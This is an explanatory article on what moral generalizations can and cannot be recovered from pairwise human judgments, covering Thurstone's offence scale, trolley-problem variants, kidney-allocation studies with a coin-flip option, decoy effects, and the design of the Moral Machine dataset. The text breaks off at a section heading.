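# Learning Moral Generalizations from Pairwise Human Judgments: What Can Be Recovered and What Is Lost

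## What pairwise moral judgments are and what people hope to learn from them

In a pairwise moral judgment, a person decides which of two outcomes is morally better or worse. The outcomes might be two ways of allocating a kidney, two crimes, or two groups of people in the path of a runaway vehicle. Researchers collect these judgments to learn moral generalizations, which are claims that go beyond the cases people saw. Examples are "patients with young children should come first" and "one death is as bad as forty broken legs".

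*Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (Flanigan and Si, 2026) lists studies that use pairwise comparisons for kidney allocation, food bank deliveries, life jacket distribution, and crash dilemmas for automated vehicles, where the best-known example is the Moral Machine, an online survey. Most of these projects use forced choice, meaning that people must pick one of two options and cannot declare a tie or decline to answer. The researchers then fit a statistical model to the answers and use it to predict answers to new pairs. They often use the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each option a score. Language model developers similarly train a reward model on human comparisons and use its scores to train an AI system.

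### Values as a comparator

The method treats a person's values as a comparator, a function that takes two outcomes, $x$ and $y$, and returns either the better one or the probability $p(x,y)$ that the person judges $x$ better than $y$. Under forced choice, $p(x,y) + p(y,x) = 1$. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) takes these probabilities to be the basic content of comparison data, however people arrived at their answers.

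A comparator is a weaker requirement than a utility function, which assigns a number to every outcome. Anyone with a utility function can compare two outcomes by picking the one with the larger number. But a person may compare every pair without hesitation even though no set of numbers reproduces their answers.

Nobody can build a whole comparator by asking people about every pair of outcomes, because 20 outcomes make 190 pairs and 1,000 make 499,500. Researchers therefore ask about a sample of pairs and infer the rest, and the assumptions they use to do so become part of the generalization.

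Some comparators return how much better one item is than another, not just which is better. QURI, a group that builds estimation software, proposes functions that take two items and return the ratio of their values, with a range of uncertainty. In its example, $5 is worth between 4.8 and 5 times as much as $1, and a 0.005% chance of death is between 4.9 and 5 times as bad as a 0.001% chance. The exchange rate between money and risk of death is far less certain. The smaller risk might be as bad as losing $10 or $100,000. Someone who converts all four items into one unit, and does not record how the estimates move together, will seem unsure whether $5 is worth more than $1. A comparator avoids this problem by estimating the ratio between $5 and $1 directly. But QURI's ratios come from people who estimate them deliberately, and a choice between two outcomes does not include a ratio.

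### Why ask for comparisons rather than ratings

An alternative to pairwise comparison is to show one outcome at a time and ask how bad it is, say from 1 to 7, but each person then has to decide what a 7 means. Across nine experiments, *How to show that a cruel prank is worse* (2026) found that rating scales could lead people to score a humiliating prank as just as immoral as a war crime involving murder, or even worse. This did not happen when the researchers supplied an explicit moral benchmark and asked for judgments relative to it. In a pairwise question, the other option serves as the benchmark. *Comparative judgement in education research* draws an analogy to weight, where people's estimates for a single object vary but they agree on which of two objects is heavier.

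Asking people to compare two items directly can be more accurate than asking them to rate each item and checking which rating is higher. Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, tested both methods with seven tasks on a crowdsourcing site. They gave each task to 100 people, randomly assigned to score items or compare them, and then converted the scores into comparisons. Direct comparisons had the lower error rate in all seven tasks. For distances between cities, the error rate was 17% for direct comparisons and 46% for converted scores. People also finished the comparison version sooner, though each answer in that version covered two items.

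It is less clear how far this carries over to ethics. City distances have a correct answer, but two of the seven tasks, rating advertising taglines and rating search results, had none, and for those the researchers counted disagreement between people as error. These two tasks most resemble moral questions, and in them the advantage of comparing shrank to two and five percentage points. A perception study, *Rating or comparing?* (Gaudreau, Persaud and Tanrikulu, 2026), also found a limited advantage when 36 people judged how expected the outcomes were in 58 videos of falling objects. Comparisons were about as reliable as ratings and only modestly more sensitive.

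Ratings are also useful because they are quick to give and can express an absolute verdict such as "acceptable". Fageot, Grossglauser and colleagues (2026), in *The Benefits of Diversity*, note that most published findings favour comparisons, but they recommend collecting both kinds of answer, especially where the exact order of the top items matters. *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators* (2026) similarly suggests using ratings to find the contenders quickly and comparisons to rank them. The case for comparisons is thus strongest where the question itself is relative.

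### Thurstone's scale of offences

The moral use of the method goes back to the psychologist Louis Thurstone. For *The Method of Paired Comparisons for Social Values* (1927), he gave 266 students at the University of Chicago a list of 19 offences, from vagrancy to homicide, arranged in all 171 possible pairs. The students underlined the more serious offence in each pair. If two seemed equal, he told them to choose anyway, "even if you have to make a sort of guess", and no pair was skipped by more than five students.

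Thurstone wanted distances as well as an order. Suppose 90% of judges call crime A worse than crime B, while only 55% call B worse than C. Then, he argued, A and B must lie further apart in seriousness than B and C. To turn shares into distances he assumed that the perceived seriousness of an offence varies around an average, following a bell curve. If $s_k$ and $s_a$ are the average seriousness of offences $k$ and $a$, the share of judges who call $k$ worse is

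$$p(k \text{ worse than } a) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{s_k - s_a}{\sigma_{ka}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and $\sigma_{ka}$ measures how much the perceived difference fluctuates. Taking $\sigma_{ka}$ as the unit, a 90% share corresponds to a distance of about 1.28 and a 55% share to about 0.13, a tenth as far. Thurstone combined each offence's distances from all the others into one scale value, and put the zero at vagrancy, the offence the students judged least serious.

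The scale fitted the answers well. It predicted that 83% of the students would call seduction worse than forgery, and 82% did. Most other predictions were also close, though some were off by eight or nine points. Each question compared only two offences, but the scale also yielded a generalization about whole categories, with all four sex offences on the list ranking above every property offence.

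The scale's order for the top two offences was the reverse of the students' direct judgment. Comparing homicide with rape, 56% called homicide worse, but rape had the higher scale value because the scale also used comparisons of each offence with the other seventeen. Thurstone thought the discrepancy might come from unreliable data. With 266 students, 56% is about two standard errors from an even split, so chance is a possible but weak explanation. Either way, a score based on all the pairs can contradict the direct judgment of one pair.

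Thurstone's scale recorded how serious these students judged each crime to be, and he allowed that their judgments might be quite wrong by some other standard. The scale also reflected its time. About seventy years later, Stone (2000), in *Thurstone's Crime Scale Re-Visited*, asked 260 college students to judge the same 171 pairs. The new scale values correlated at 0.51 with the old ones, so one set accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in the other, though Stone called the similarity remarkable. Bootlegging had dropped sharply, and homicide now ranked as the most serious crime.

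### Three rescue programmes and four terms

In a fictional example, an agency can fund one of three rescue programmes. Programme A would spare a thousand people a week of illness, Programme B would cure fifty people of chronic pain, and Programme C would save four lives. Each programme helps fewer people than the one before it, but helps each person more.

Suppose Ana judges A better than B, and B better than C. Transitivity requires her to judge A better than C. If she picks C over A instead, her answers form a cycle, and no scores can represent them, because A's score would have to be higher than B's, B's higher than C's, and C's higher than A's.

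Noise is variation in one person's answers that reflects no difference in what the person values. Ana might prefer A to B but choose B on two days out of ten because she is tired or reads carelessly. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked over 400 people which of two hypothetical patients should get a kidney, and included the same six pairs in every session. On average, people changed their answer to a repeated pair between 6% and 20% of the time, and more often when the pair involved more trade-offs. Some of these reversals may not be noise, since people may have reconsidered and changed their minds.

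Heterogeneity means that people differ in what they value. If 60 out of 100 people always choose A over B and the other 40 always choose B, the pairwise share for A (the fraction of answers that favour it) is 60%. This split comes entirely from disagreement between people, with no noise in their answers.

A feature of people's values is identifiable if unlimited data of the kind collected would determine it. Suppose that in a different group, all 100 people are torn and each chooses A with a probability of 60%, so the expected share for A is also 60%. If each person answers once, we could not tell from even a million respondents which kind of group they came from, so the balance of noise and heterogeneity is unidentifiable. Asking each person again would distinguish the two cases. Thurstone's table of shares has the same limitation, because each of his 266 students judged each pair only once.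 His reasoning began with one observer who judges the same pairs repeatedly, and he called applying it to the students a weak point in the argument.

### What one might want to learn

The most modest goal is a ranking, such as A above B above C. This requires answers that form an order and comparisons that link all the options, directly or through other options. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2015) points out that scores are not identifiable if the options fall into groups with no comparisons between them.

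An agency dividing a budget will also want a trade-off rate between two goods, such as how many weeks of illness should count as much as one death. In the kidney study, Keswani and colleagues fitted a weight to each feature of a patient, and the ratio of two weights gives the trade-off rate between those features. If a dependent child had a weight of 0.6 and a year of life gained had a weight of 0.2, one child would count as much as three years of life gained.

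Strength of preference is harder to measure. Thurstone inferred it from the size of the majority, but nearly everyone would agree that saving five people is better than saving four of those five, even though the difference is only one life. Some evidence suggests that people do have a sense of moral distance. In *Moral severity is represented as a domain general magnitude*, participants saw every possible pair from a set of 20 violations and chose the worse one in each. They decided faster when the two violations were further apart in severity. This distance effect also appears when people compare sizes or numbers.

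Law and professional ethics often need a line between the permitted and the forbidden. Comparisons alone cannot locate that line, because A can be better than B when both are admirable or both are wrong, and adding the same amount to every score leaves every predicted choice unchanged. Thurstone set the zero of his scale at vagrancy for convenience, which did not imply that vagrancy was innocent. Fageot and colleagues get a threshold by using ratings as well. Their model treats each rating as a comparison with an imaginary item on the borderline and estimates where that item lies.

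People who must defend a decision usually want a rule stated in words. Ana's preferences for A over B and B over C fit "help as many people as possible" and "treat the mildest cases first" equally well. One response is to ask people for their reasons. In *CoVal*, a project at OpenAI, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) collected written criteria alongside people's rankings of AI responses. They found that scores derived from the criteria predicted human rankings outside the original sample.

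Finally, one may want to know how views vary within a population. A public agency has reason to treat a 60–40 split between two groups with firm views differently from the same split among people who are all unsure, even if it funds programme A in both cases.

Learning any of these six things from comparisons takes several steps, and a generalization that holds up at one step can fail at the next. Researchers write the questions, gather the answers, check that the answers form an order, fit scores, and combine different people's scores into one ranking. They then have to work out what more answers could never settle, state rules, and test those rules on new decisions.

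## Writing the questions: what a forced choice between two outcomes leaves out

The writer of a pairwise question decides what respondents see and which answers they may give. The usual format describes two outcomes of a single case and requires a choice between them. It leaves out how each outcome comes about, what happens in other cases, whether the respondent is able to decide, and what other options exist.

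### How the outcome comes about

A trolley problem is a choice about whether to cause one death to prevent several. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020), in *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries*, put three versions to 70,000 visitors to the Moral Machine website. In each version, a runaway boxcar will kill five people unless a man in blue acts, and if he acts, one person dies instead. In Switch, he diverts the boxcar onto a side track where one person is standing. In Loop, the side track curves back towards the five, and the boxcar stops only because it hits the one person there. In Footbridge, he pushes a large person off a bridge into the boxcar's path.

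Averaged across countries, 81% of people chose the sacrifice in Switch, 72% in Loop and 51% in Footbridge. The order was the same in all 42 countries. The visitors were not typical of their countries. Of the roughly 20,000 who described themselves, three quarters were men and three quarters were under 32. This gives more reason to doubt the exact percentages than the order, which earlier, smaller studies had also mostly found.

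No function of the number of deaths can produce these answers. All three versions compare one death with five, so a comparator that depends only on deaths must return the same probability for each, however steeply badness rises with the number of deaths. The best single value, 68%, is 13 points too low for Switch and 17 too high for Footbridge. Differences between people cannot explain the gap either. Everyone in the sample answered all three versions, so in the average country at least 30% of people (81 minus 51) must have accepted the sacrifice in Switch and rejected it in Footbridge.

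The question, "What should the man in blue do?", may be part of the explanation. Someone can believe that one death is a better outcome than five and still believe that pushing a person off a bridge is wrong. Their answer would then be about the act and wouldn't show how they rank the outcomes. Awad and colleagues also found that people endorsed sacrifice less in countries where it is harder to form new relationships, and they suggest that refusing to sacrifice someone makes a person look trustworthy. A researcher therefore has to choose between asking which outcome is better and asking what someone should do. An agency that will act on the answers usually needs to know what people think someone should do.

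A defender of outcome comparisons can reply that the outcomes were described too thinly. "One person dies" is the same in all three versions, but "one person dies because someone pushed them" is not. Suppose the description also records whether the death is the means of saving the five ($M = 1$) and whether the man uses physical force on the victim ($F = 1$). A simple model in the style of Bradley-Terry is then

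$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = g - mM - fF,$$

where $p$ is the share who choose the sacrifice, $g$ is the advantage of one death over five, and $m$ and $f$ are the penalties for using the person as a means and for using force. Switch has neither feature, Loop has the first and Footbridge has both. The three averages give $g = 1.45$, $m = 0.51$ and $f = 0.90$, so force counts for about 60% as much as the difference between five deaths and one.

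The model has three unknowns, so it can fit almost any three percentages. This apparent moral generalization can therefore be tested only with a fourth case, in which the man pushes someone but the death is a side effect. The model predicts 63% approval for that case. The coding is also open to dispute, since many people find it hard to say whether the death in Loop is intended or merely foreseen.

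Redescribing outcomes also weakens transitivity as a constraint on people's answers, and more so with each added detail. Suppose someone's answers about A, B and C form a cycle. A sympathetic researcher could treat "A when the alternative was B" and "A when the alternative was C" as different outcomes. If B and C are split the same way, the three questions involve six different outcomes and the cycle disappears. But transitivity only constrains answers when the same outcome appears in more than one comparison. If every difference counts, no set of answers can violate transitivity, and an answer about A in one question implies nothing about A in the next.

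Researchers can avoid this by deciding in advance which differences count. For example, they might count how a death is caused but not which alternative it was paired with. They can then vary each chosen feature independently and test whether the fitted penalties carry over to new cases. Choosing the features is itself a moral judgment, and the researchers make it themselves unless they also ask people which features should count.

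### Priorities about the whole policy

Some moral views are about a pattern of decisions. For example, a person may want medicine divided fairly between two villages without caring which village gets any particular delivery. Flanigan and Si study what happens when someone with such views answers questions about one case at a time.

They start with a policy $F$, which assigns a decision to every case. Each of a person's priorities, such as saving the most people or treating groups equally, ranks whole policies and gives policy $F$ a score $u_j(F)$. Each priority also has a weight. To see what priority $j$ implies about choosing $y$ or $y'$ in case $x$, they change the policy in that case and leave it alone everywhere else:

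$$\Delta_j^F = u_j(F_{x \to y}) - u_j(F_{x \to y'}).$$

If this difference is the same whatever the policy does in other cases, the priority is perfectly separable, and a question about one case can capture it. If the difference can be positive or negative depending on what the policy does in other cases, the priority is inseparable.

Their two-case example is easier to follow with villages. Two equally useful deliveries of medicine arrive, one in spring and one in autumn, and each must go to one of two villages, North or South. An egalitarian priority gives a policy a score of 1 if each village gets one delivery and 0 if one village gets both. We ask Ana where the spring delivery should go.

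| Where the autumn delivery goes | Score if spring goes to North | Score if spring goes to South | Better choice for spring |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | 0 | 1 | South |
| South | 1 | 0 | North |

The question does not mention autumn. If Ana gives the two possibilities equal weight, her egalitarianism favours neither village, and it also favours neither when someone asks her about autumn.

Suppose Ana also has relatives in North, and she puts a weight of 0.9 on equality and 0.1 on helping her family. Equality cancels out in both questions, so she leans towards North both times because of her family. A researcher who fits a standard model will conclude that Ana cares only about her relatives and will send both deliveries to North. By her own weights, that policy scores 0.1, while splitting the deliveries evenly scores 0.95.

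More answers would not correct the mistake. Flanigan and Si prove that when a priority cancels out in this way in every question, the person's answers are indistinguishable from those of someone who lacks the priority. The strength of Ana's answers does not help either. Her lean towards North is slight, but so could be the lean of a person who cares only about family and answers carelessly, and the researcher does not know how noisy Ana's answers are. Her weight on equality could be anything from zero up to, but not including, one.

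Exact cancellation requires a symmetrical set of cases. In asymmetrical sets, the priority does affect the answers, but a researcher can misread the effect. Suppose North has 60% of the population and Ana wants each village's share of deliveries to match its share of the population as closely as possible. The mismatch is the sum of the squared gaps between each village's actual and ideal shares. It is 0.02 if each village gets one delivery, 0.32 if North gets both, and 0.72 if South gets both.

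If the autumn delivery goes to South, sending the spring delivery to North cuts the mismatch by 0.70. If the autumn delivery goes to North, sending the spring delivery to South cuts it by 0.30. On average North looks better, so Ana answers "North" for spring and, by the same reasoning, for autumn. The obvious generalization is "always choose North", which fits both answers but produces a policy with sixteen times the mismatch of the one she wants.

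Flanigan and Si show that egalitarianism, proportionality and equal treatment can all cancel out completely. They define equal treatment as making the same decision in two cases that differ only in something like the patient's ethnicity. A question about just one of the cases cannot reveal whether someone values equal treatment, because either decision is acceptable as long as the decision in the other case is the same.

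These results depend on an assumption about how people fill in the missing cases. In the model, a person considers every possible policy and treats them all alike. A real person might instead picture current practice. If Ana thinks South has been neglected for years, she may answer "South" both times, and her concern for equality will affect her answers after all. But someone who simply favours South could give the same answers, so the researcher could not tell the two apart unless the question stated what happens in the other cases.

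The most direct remedy is to ask about policies. A single answer to "One delivery each, or both to North?" reveals Ana's egalitarianism. The number of policies grows quickly, with over a million for 20 cases with two options each, but researchers could compare small bundles of cases or policies that differ in a few chosen ways. Flanigan and Si propose asking people to state their priorities in words, turning each priority into a score for policies, and using comparisons only to estimate the weights. They have not tested this on people, and it would still need richer questions for any priority that cancels out. It is also hard to translate "be fair to both villages" into a formula, because several fit the words and Ana may not know which one she means.

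### Being torn and not caring

A forced choice also hides whether a person could decide. Flanigan and Si distinguish two ways of being undecided. A person is indifferent when nothing they care about favours either option much, such as when a trolley will hit either a plastic bag or an old sandwich. A person is in conflict when strong considerations favour each side, such as when the trolley will hit either their mother or 1,000 strangers.

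In the model, $s^+$ is the total weight of the considerations for the first option and $s^-$ the total for the second. The person is indifferent if the sum $s^+ + s^-$ falls below a threshold, and in conflict if the sum is large enough but the difference is small relative to it. For example, a person with scores of 0.02 and 0.01 is indifferent, while a person with scores of 0.45 and 0.40 is in conflict. A Bradley-Terry model uses only the differences, 0.01 and 0.05, and predicts a nearly even split in both cases.

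People seem to have trouble with moral comparisons. *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025) reports interviews in which people talked through choices between kidney patients. Two participants changed their minds about whether a patient's dependants mattered once they had to give reasons, and four wanted more information before making a firm judgment. One participant said "I wouldn't sleep well after making this decision" about choosing between a patient who would gain ten years and had a dependant, and a patient who would gain twenty years and had none.

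Flanigan and Si read the transcripts of all 20 interviews, each covering three comparisons, and found signs of indecision in 18. Eight participants showed them in at least two comparisons. The signs included hedging and self-correction, which people also produce when they are just thinking aloud, so 18 is probably too high.

### What people do when they can flip a coin

In *Indecision Modeling*, McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020) tested what happens when people can decline to choose. They asked 15 questions about which of two patients should get a kidney, describing each patient by age, drinking and number of young dependants. One group of 60 had to pick a patient, and another group of 62 could also answer "flip a coin". The second group chose the coin flip for 275 of its 930 answers, or 30%.

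Researchers often treat a request to flip a coin as a tie, either discarding it or giving half a vote to each side. The right treatment would reproduce the result from the group that had to choose a patient, where the more popular patient of each pair got 83% of the choices. Discarding the coin flips gives 89%, and splitting them gives 77%. McElfresh and colleagues rejected both treatments in statistical tests. If the two groups were otherwise alike, about 71% of the coin flips would have gone to the more popular patient under forced choice. People who prefer a coin flip often do lean one way, but less than those who choose a patient.

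Forcing people to choose can also turn a slight preference into near-unanimity. McElfresh and colleagues report that when people had to give a kidney to one of two patients, identical except that one had three drinks a week and the other had four, they overwhelmingly chose the lighter drinker. When they could flip a coin instead, most preferred to do that. A researcher who had only the forced answers and followed Thurstone's reasoning about large majorities would conclude that one weekly drink makes a big moral difference. Yet most of these people seem to have thought the difference too small to decide who gets a kidney.

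In a second study, McElfresh and colleagues compared several explanations for why people flip the coin. Each model assigns a value $u$ to each patient and a score to each of the three possible answers. It then adds random noise to the scores and predicts the answer with the highest total. In the Min-δ model, choosing patient $i$ over patient $j$ scores $u(i) - u(j)$, and flipping the coin scores a fixed threshold $\lambda$. The model therefore tends to predict a coin flip when the patients' values differ by less than $\lambda$. The other models predict a coin flip under different conditions. The researchers fitted all the models to the answers of 106 people who had used the coin at least once, with 40 comparisons per person.

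| Model | When the person prefers to flip a coin | People it fitted best |
|---|---|---|
| Min-δ | The patients are close in value | 29 |
| Max-δ | The patients are far apart in value | 11 |
| Min-U | Both patients have low value | 8 |
| Max-U | Both patients have high value | 22 |
| Dom | Neither patient is better on every feature | 0 |

Of the remaining 36 people, a neural network fitted 30 best, a standard choice model fitted 5 and random answering fitted 1. The usual assumption that people are undecided only between near-equals thus fits a good number of people but fails for many others. Each model was fitted to only 20 answers per person and tested on another 20, so the counts are weak evidence of which explanation is true of any individual. Eleven people also appeared to flip coins when one patient was far better, which McElfresh and colleagues find hard to explain.

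Max-U was the best fit for 22 people who could flip a coin, but for only one of the 132 who were forced to choose. Perhaps people who would flip a coin between two deserving patients decide some other way when they can't. McElfresh and colleagues also acknowledge that their modelling assumptions may be wrong.

The wording of the extra option matters too. "Flip a coin" describes a procedure, and someone with a clear preference may still choose it because they think a lottery is fair or because they do not want the responsibility. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025), which puts kidney choices to language models, varies the wording and includes options such as "Both patients deserve the kidney". Guzmán and colleagues offered compromise answers, and replications of the Moral Machine have included a "treat equally" option.

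### Values without a common measure

Some philosophers argue that being unable to rank two options can be the correct response to them. Chang (2013), in *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)*, calls two items incommensurable when they "lack a common measure". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* uses the term more narrowly, for cases where neither item is better and the two are not equally good.

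The main argument for such cases is the small improvement argument. The philosopher Joseph Raz imagined someone choosing between a successful career as a lawyer and one as a clarinettist, where neither seems better. If the two were exactly equal, any slight improvement to the legal career, such as a little more pay, would make it the better choice. The extra pay does not seem to do that, so the careers were not equal.

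The same argument applies to the rescue programmes. Suppose Ben cannot rank Programme B, which cures fifty people of chronic pain, against Programme C, which saves four lives. Programme B+ is the same as B but cures fifty-one people. Ben is sure that B+ is better than B, but he still cannot rank B+ against C. If a researcher records "cannot decide" as a tie, no set of scores can match all three of Ben's answers, because B and B+ would both have to equal C even though B+ must score higher than B.

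Min-δ accounts for only part of this. A threshold large enough to leave Ben undecided between B+ and C will usually leave him undecided between B+ and B too, since they differ by a single cure. Flanigan and Si's model does better because it compares the evidence on each side. All the evidence points the same way when Ben compares B+ with B, so he can choose as long as one extra cure is enough to make him care. He can still be undecided between B+ and C because the evidence there remains split.

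Ben's case also suggests how a survey can tell the two kinds of indecision apart. After someone declines to choose, the researcher can slightly improve one option and ask again. A person who thought the options exactly equal should now choose the improved one, while a person in conflict will often still be undecided. A person who thinks the improvement too trivial to settle the choice will also stay undecided, as many did over the extra drink, so the test needs an improvement that clearly matters.

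Philosophers disagree about what the small improvement argument proves. One reply is that Ben could rank the programmes if he had full knowledge. John Broome has defended another, that "better than" is vague in the way that "bald" is. On that view, B is better than C, worse than C or equally good, but it is indeterminate which. Several philosophers have published counterexamples to a principle about comparatives that Broome's argument relies on, but others defend the vagueness view as simpler than adding new kinds of value relation.

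Ruth Chang takes a third view, that two items can be "on a par", a fourth relation alongside better, worse and equal. Her example is the creativity of Mozart and Michelangelo. Neither seems more creative, and their work is too different for the two to be exactly equal. But Mozart is clearly more creative than a very bad sculptor, and a chain of small improvements leads from that sculptor up to Michelangelo. Chang argues that no small step could turn a comparable pair into an incomparable one, so Mozart and Michelangelo must be comparable in some way.

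These views give a researcher different reasons to offer more than two answers. If Ben lacks knowledge, more facts or more time might let him choose, so it makes sense to let him ask for them. If "better" is vague, forcing an answer makes him pick one of several acceptable ways to make it precise. In Wlodek Rabinowicz's version of parity, two options are on a par when it is reasonable to prefer either one, so two people who give opposite answers may both be right. None of the three views supports taking "I cannot decide" to mean that the options are equally good.

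### How much forced answers distort, and what a way out gains

Flanigan and Si used simulations to estimate the loss. They created 40 artificial people, each with different weights on five features of a recipient. A learning program chose which pairs to ask about and tried to recover the weights, assuming a Bradley-Terry model. Artificial people who were indifferent or conflicted still had to answer, and did so in one of three ways. The losses below are shares of the difference in value between the best and worst available choices.

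| How the person answers when undecided | Average loss from the learned rule | Worst-case loss |
|---|---|---|
| Picks at random | 0.5% | 21% |
| Follows their most important deciding feature | 1.1% | 17% |
| Picks the recipient most like themselves | 2.6% | 39% |

The learned rule usually made good choices, even though its weights were off by 14% to 24% of the largest possible error. The errors were also systematic. In 38 of 40 runs, people who fell back on their most important feature appeared to care about it even more than they did, and in 35 of 40, people who favoured recipients like themselves appeared to value their own characteristics. These errors may be acceptable if the rule only has to decide typical cases well, but they are a bigger problem for reporting a trade-off rate, such as how many years of life a dependent child is worth, because that rate is calculated directly from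 the distorted weights.

Allowing people to report indecision made the estimated weights much more accurate. With moderate indecision, a program that used these reports reached a weight error below 0.05, on a scale that runs to 2, after about 25 questions. After 100 questions its error was 0.014, while a program given forced answers from a respondent who exactly matched its assumptions still had an error of 0.16. Reports of indecision help because they place the person near the point where the considerations balance, while a choice shows only which side of that point the person is on.

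Discarding the undecided answers was the worst of the three approaches, with an error of 0.34 after 100 questions. The discarded answers are not a random sample, so even unlimited questions might not lead to the right weights. Letting people report conflict and indifference separately, instead of giving them a single "cannot decide" button, made almost no difference. One button is therefore enough for estimating weights, unless survey designers also want to know where people are torn and where they do not mind.

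The gains may be smaller with real people. The artificial respondents reported their indecision accurately, apart from some noise, whereas real people may claim to be undecided to save effort. The learning program also chose its questions to suit the answers it could receive, and Flanigan and Si expect less benefit from questions drawn at random. Where indecision was most widespread, the ideal forced respondent did better. A cautious design would give the extra option to a random half of respondents, as McElfresh and colleagues did, so that researchers can see how much the forced answers depend on the format.

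### Options that nobody chooses

Real decisions often involve more than two options, and a comparator trained on pairs is useful for them only if the choice between two options does not depend on what else is available. Economists call this the independence of irrelevant alternatives. In *Ethical choice reversals*, Hao and Lewis (2024) tested it with moral choices by adding a decoy, a third option clearly worse than one of the other two.

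In one scenario, participants must choose a rescue plan for a town hit by a hurricane. Plan A has a 40% chance of saving 25 people, and Plan B has a 30% chance of saving 33. The expected number of lives saved is nearly equal, at 10 and 9.9. In one version of the question, the decoy is a 40% chance of saving 22 people, which is plainly worse than A. In the other, it is a 25% chance of saving 33, which is plainly worse than B. Each participant saw both versions, so the researchers could check whether the same person switched plans.

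If the decoy has no influence, people should switch towards the option it is meant to favour about as often as they switch away from it. In the second experiment, 475 people answered two versions of questions on several subjects, including overcrowded jails and the treatment of workers, on different days. When the decoy was worse than the option it was meant to favour in one respect, 22% of the paired answers switched towards that option and 15% switched away. When the decoy was worse in both respects, 23% switched in each direction, so there was no overall effect.

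The third experiment, with 456 people, gave a cleaner result. People switched in the expected direction in 9% to 10% of pairs and the other way in 4% to 5%. Both rates were lower than before, possibly because people saw both versions in one sitting and remembered their first answer. The decoy produced a net shift of about five points, and roughly four in five pairs of answers did not change. An earlier experiment with only 51 students, using only the rescue plans, found a strong effect. Of the pairs in which people switched between A and B, 84% went in the expected direction when the decoy was worse in one respect and 76% when it was worse in both. With control decoys that were worse than both main options, the figure was 33%.

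The effect varied a lot between scenarios. In the second experiment, when people chose between boots from companies that paid their workers differently, most switches were in the opposite direction to the one the decoy was expected to cause. After Hao and Lewis widened the price differences, more than 80% were in the expected direction. Some of the variation arises because people disagree about which option is worse. One question relied on the assumption that robbing someone to help a sick child is more forgivable than doing so to help a sick parent. A participant who thinks the opposite would consider the intended decoy the better of those two options.

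Hao and Lewis favour an explanation in which people estimate each option's overall value imprecisely and also compare options feature by feature. People can easily see that A beats its decoy, and this can be useful evidence that A is good when their estimates are imprecise. Hao and Lewis therefore do not conclude that people who switch are irrational. In a companion experiment with money gambles, people who switched more in the expected direction earned more on average, although there was no such link in the rescue choices.

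If that explanation is right, a person with stable values may choose differently depending on which options are offered. Every question in the experiments had three options, so the results do not show what the same people would have said about A and B alone. To find out, researchers would need to ask some people about the pair and others about the pair plus a randomly chosen third option. The pairwise answers can be used for larger sets of options where the preference between A and B stays the same. Where it changes, describing A as "A with a worse version of A on offer" would remove the inconsistency, but then answers about the pair could no longer be used to work out how to choose among three options.

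## Gathering answers from large crowds: the Moral Machine and other dilemma datasets

The Moral Machine is a website that shows visitors a self-driving car whose brakes have failed. The car can stay on course and kill one group or swerve and kill another, and the visitor clicks on the outcome they prefer. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) analysed 39.61 million of these forced choices, made by about 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories between June 2016 and December 2017. A crowd this large can answer far more questions than Thurstone's 266 students could. But the participants were not chosen to represent a wider population, and each person saw only a tiny fraction of the possible dilemmas.

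### How the site generated its dilemmas

The dilemmas vary nine attributes. Six describe the two groups: species (humans or pets), number, age, gender, fitness and social status. The other three are whether the car has to swerve to spare a group, whether the group's members are passengers or pedestrians, and whether the pedestrians are crossing legally.

Visitors answer in sessions of 13 dilemmas. Two dilemmas test each of the six group attributes, and one is entirely random. The site builds the groups from 20 characters, including a baby in a stroller, a female doctor, a homeless person and a cat, with one to five characters on each side. To test age, for example, it might put a boy and a woman against an elderly man and an elderly woman. It then sets the three features of the situation at random, which gives 18 versions of every pair of groups.

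Awad and colleagues count about 26 million distinct dilemmas, excluding the random ones, but some attributes have far more than others. Each of the six group attributes received roughly 6 million answers. The age attribute has only 8,298 dilemmas, so each got more than 700 answers on average, while the number attribute has about 21 million, most of which got none. The choice between one boy and one elderly man came up about 200,000 times across its 18 versions.

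The site also restricted which groups it compared. Both sides had the same number of characters unless the dilemma was about number, in which case the site created two identical groups and added characters to one of them. Visitors therefore chose between one boy and one elderly man, for example, or between two women and the same two women plus a doctor. Only the random dilemmas could compare one boy with two elderly men. As a result, only about 3 million of the 40 million answers can help estimate how many older people count for as much as one child, and those answers are spread over 14 billion possible comparisons.

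### The main preferences and the country clusters

Awad and colleagues summarised each attribute by its average marginal component effect (AMCE), the average change in a group's chance of being spared when that attribute changes and the others vary at random. The strongest preferences were for sparing humans over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. The AMCE for age was 0.49. Since a younger group always faced an older one, about 75% of choices spared the younger group. The AMCE for staying on course was only 0.06, a split of about 53% to 47%. Visitors also tended to spare women over men, fit people over large people, executives over homeless people, and pedestrians who crossed legally over jaywalkers.

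The size of these effects depends partly on which dilemmas the site showed. For most of the project, dilemmas about gender always put women against men. The team later added some dilemmas with similar groups on both sides but left them out of the main results. Awad and colleagues expect that giving these dilemmas equal weight would halve the effects of species, age, gender, fitness and status, increase those of swerving, passengers and legality, and leave the effect of number unchanged. The direction of each preference would stay the same, but their order of importance could change even if everyone's values stayed the same.

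The researchers took the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents, standardised each country's nine effects, and grouped countries with similar profiles, finding three clusters. The Western cluster contains North America and much of Europe, the Eastern cluster includes Japan, Indonesia and Pakistan, and the Southern cluster combines Latin America with France and some territories with French ties. The preference for sparing the young was weaker in the Eastern cluster and stronger in the Southern one, where people also had a weaker preference for sparing humans over pets and a stronger one for sparing women. Standardised scores only show how a country compares with the others, so a low score for sparing the young does not mean that people there would rather spare the old.

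Some of these preferences conflict with existing rules. Germany's 2017 ethics guidelines for automated driving prohibit distinctions based on personal features such as age. Awad and colleagues warn of a backlash the first time a car sacrifices a child, though they do not argue that policymakers must follow public opinion.

### Who answered, and what reweighting can repair

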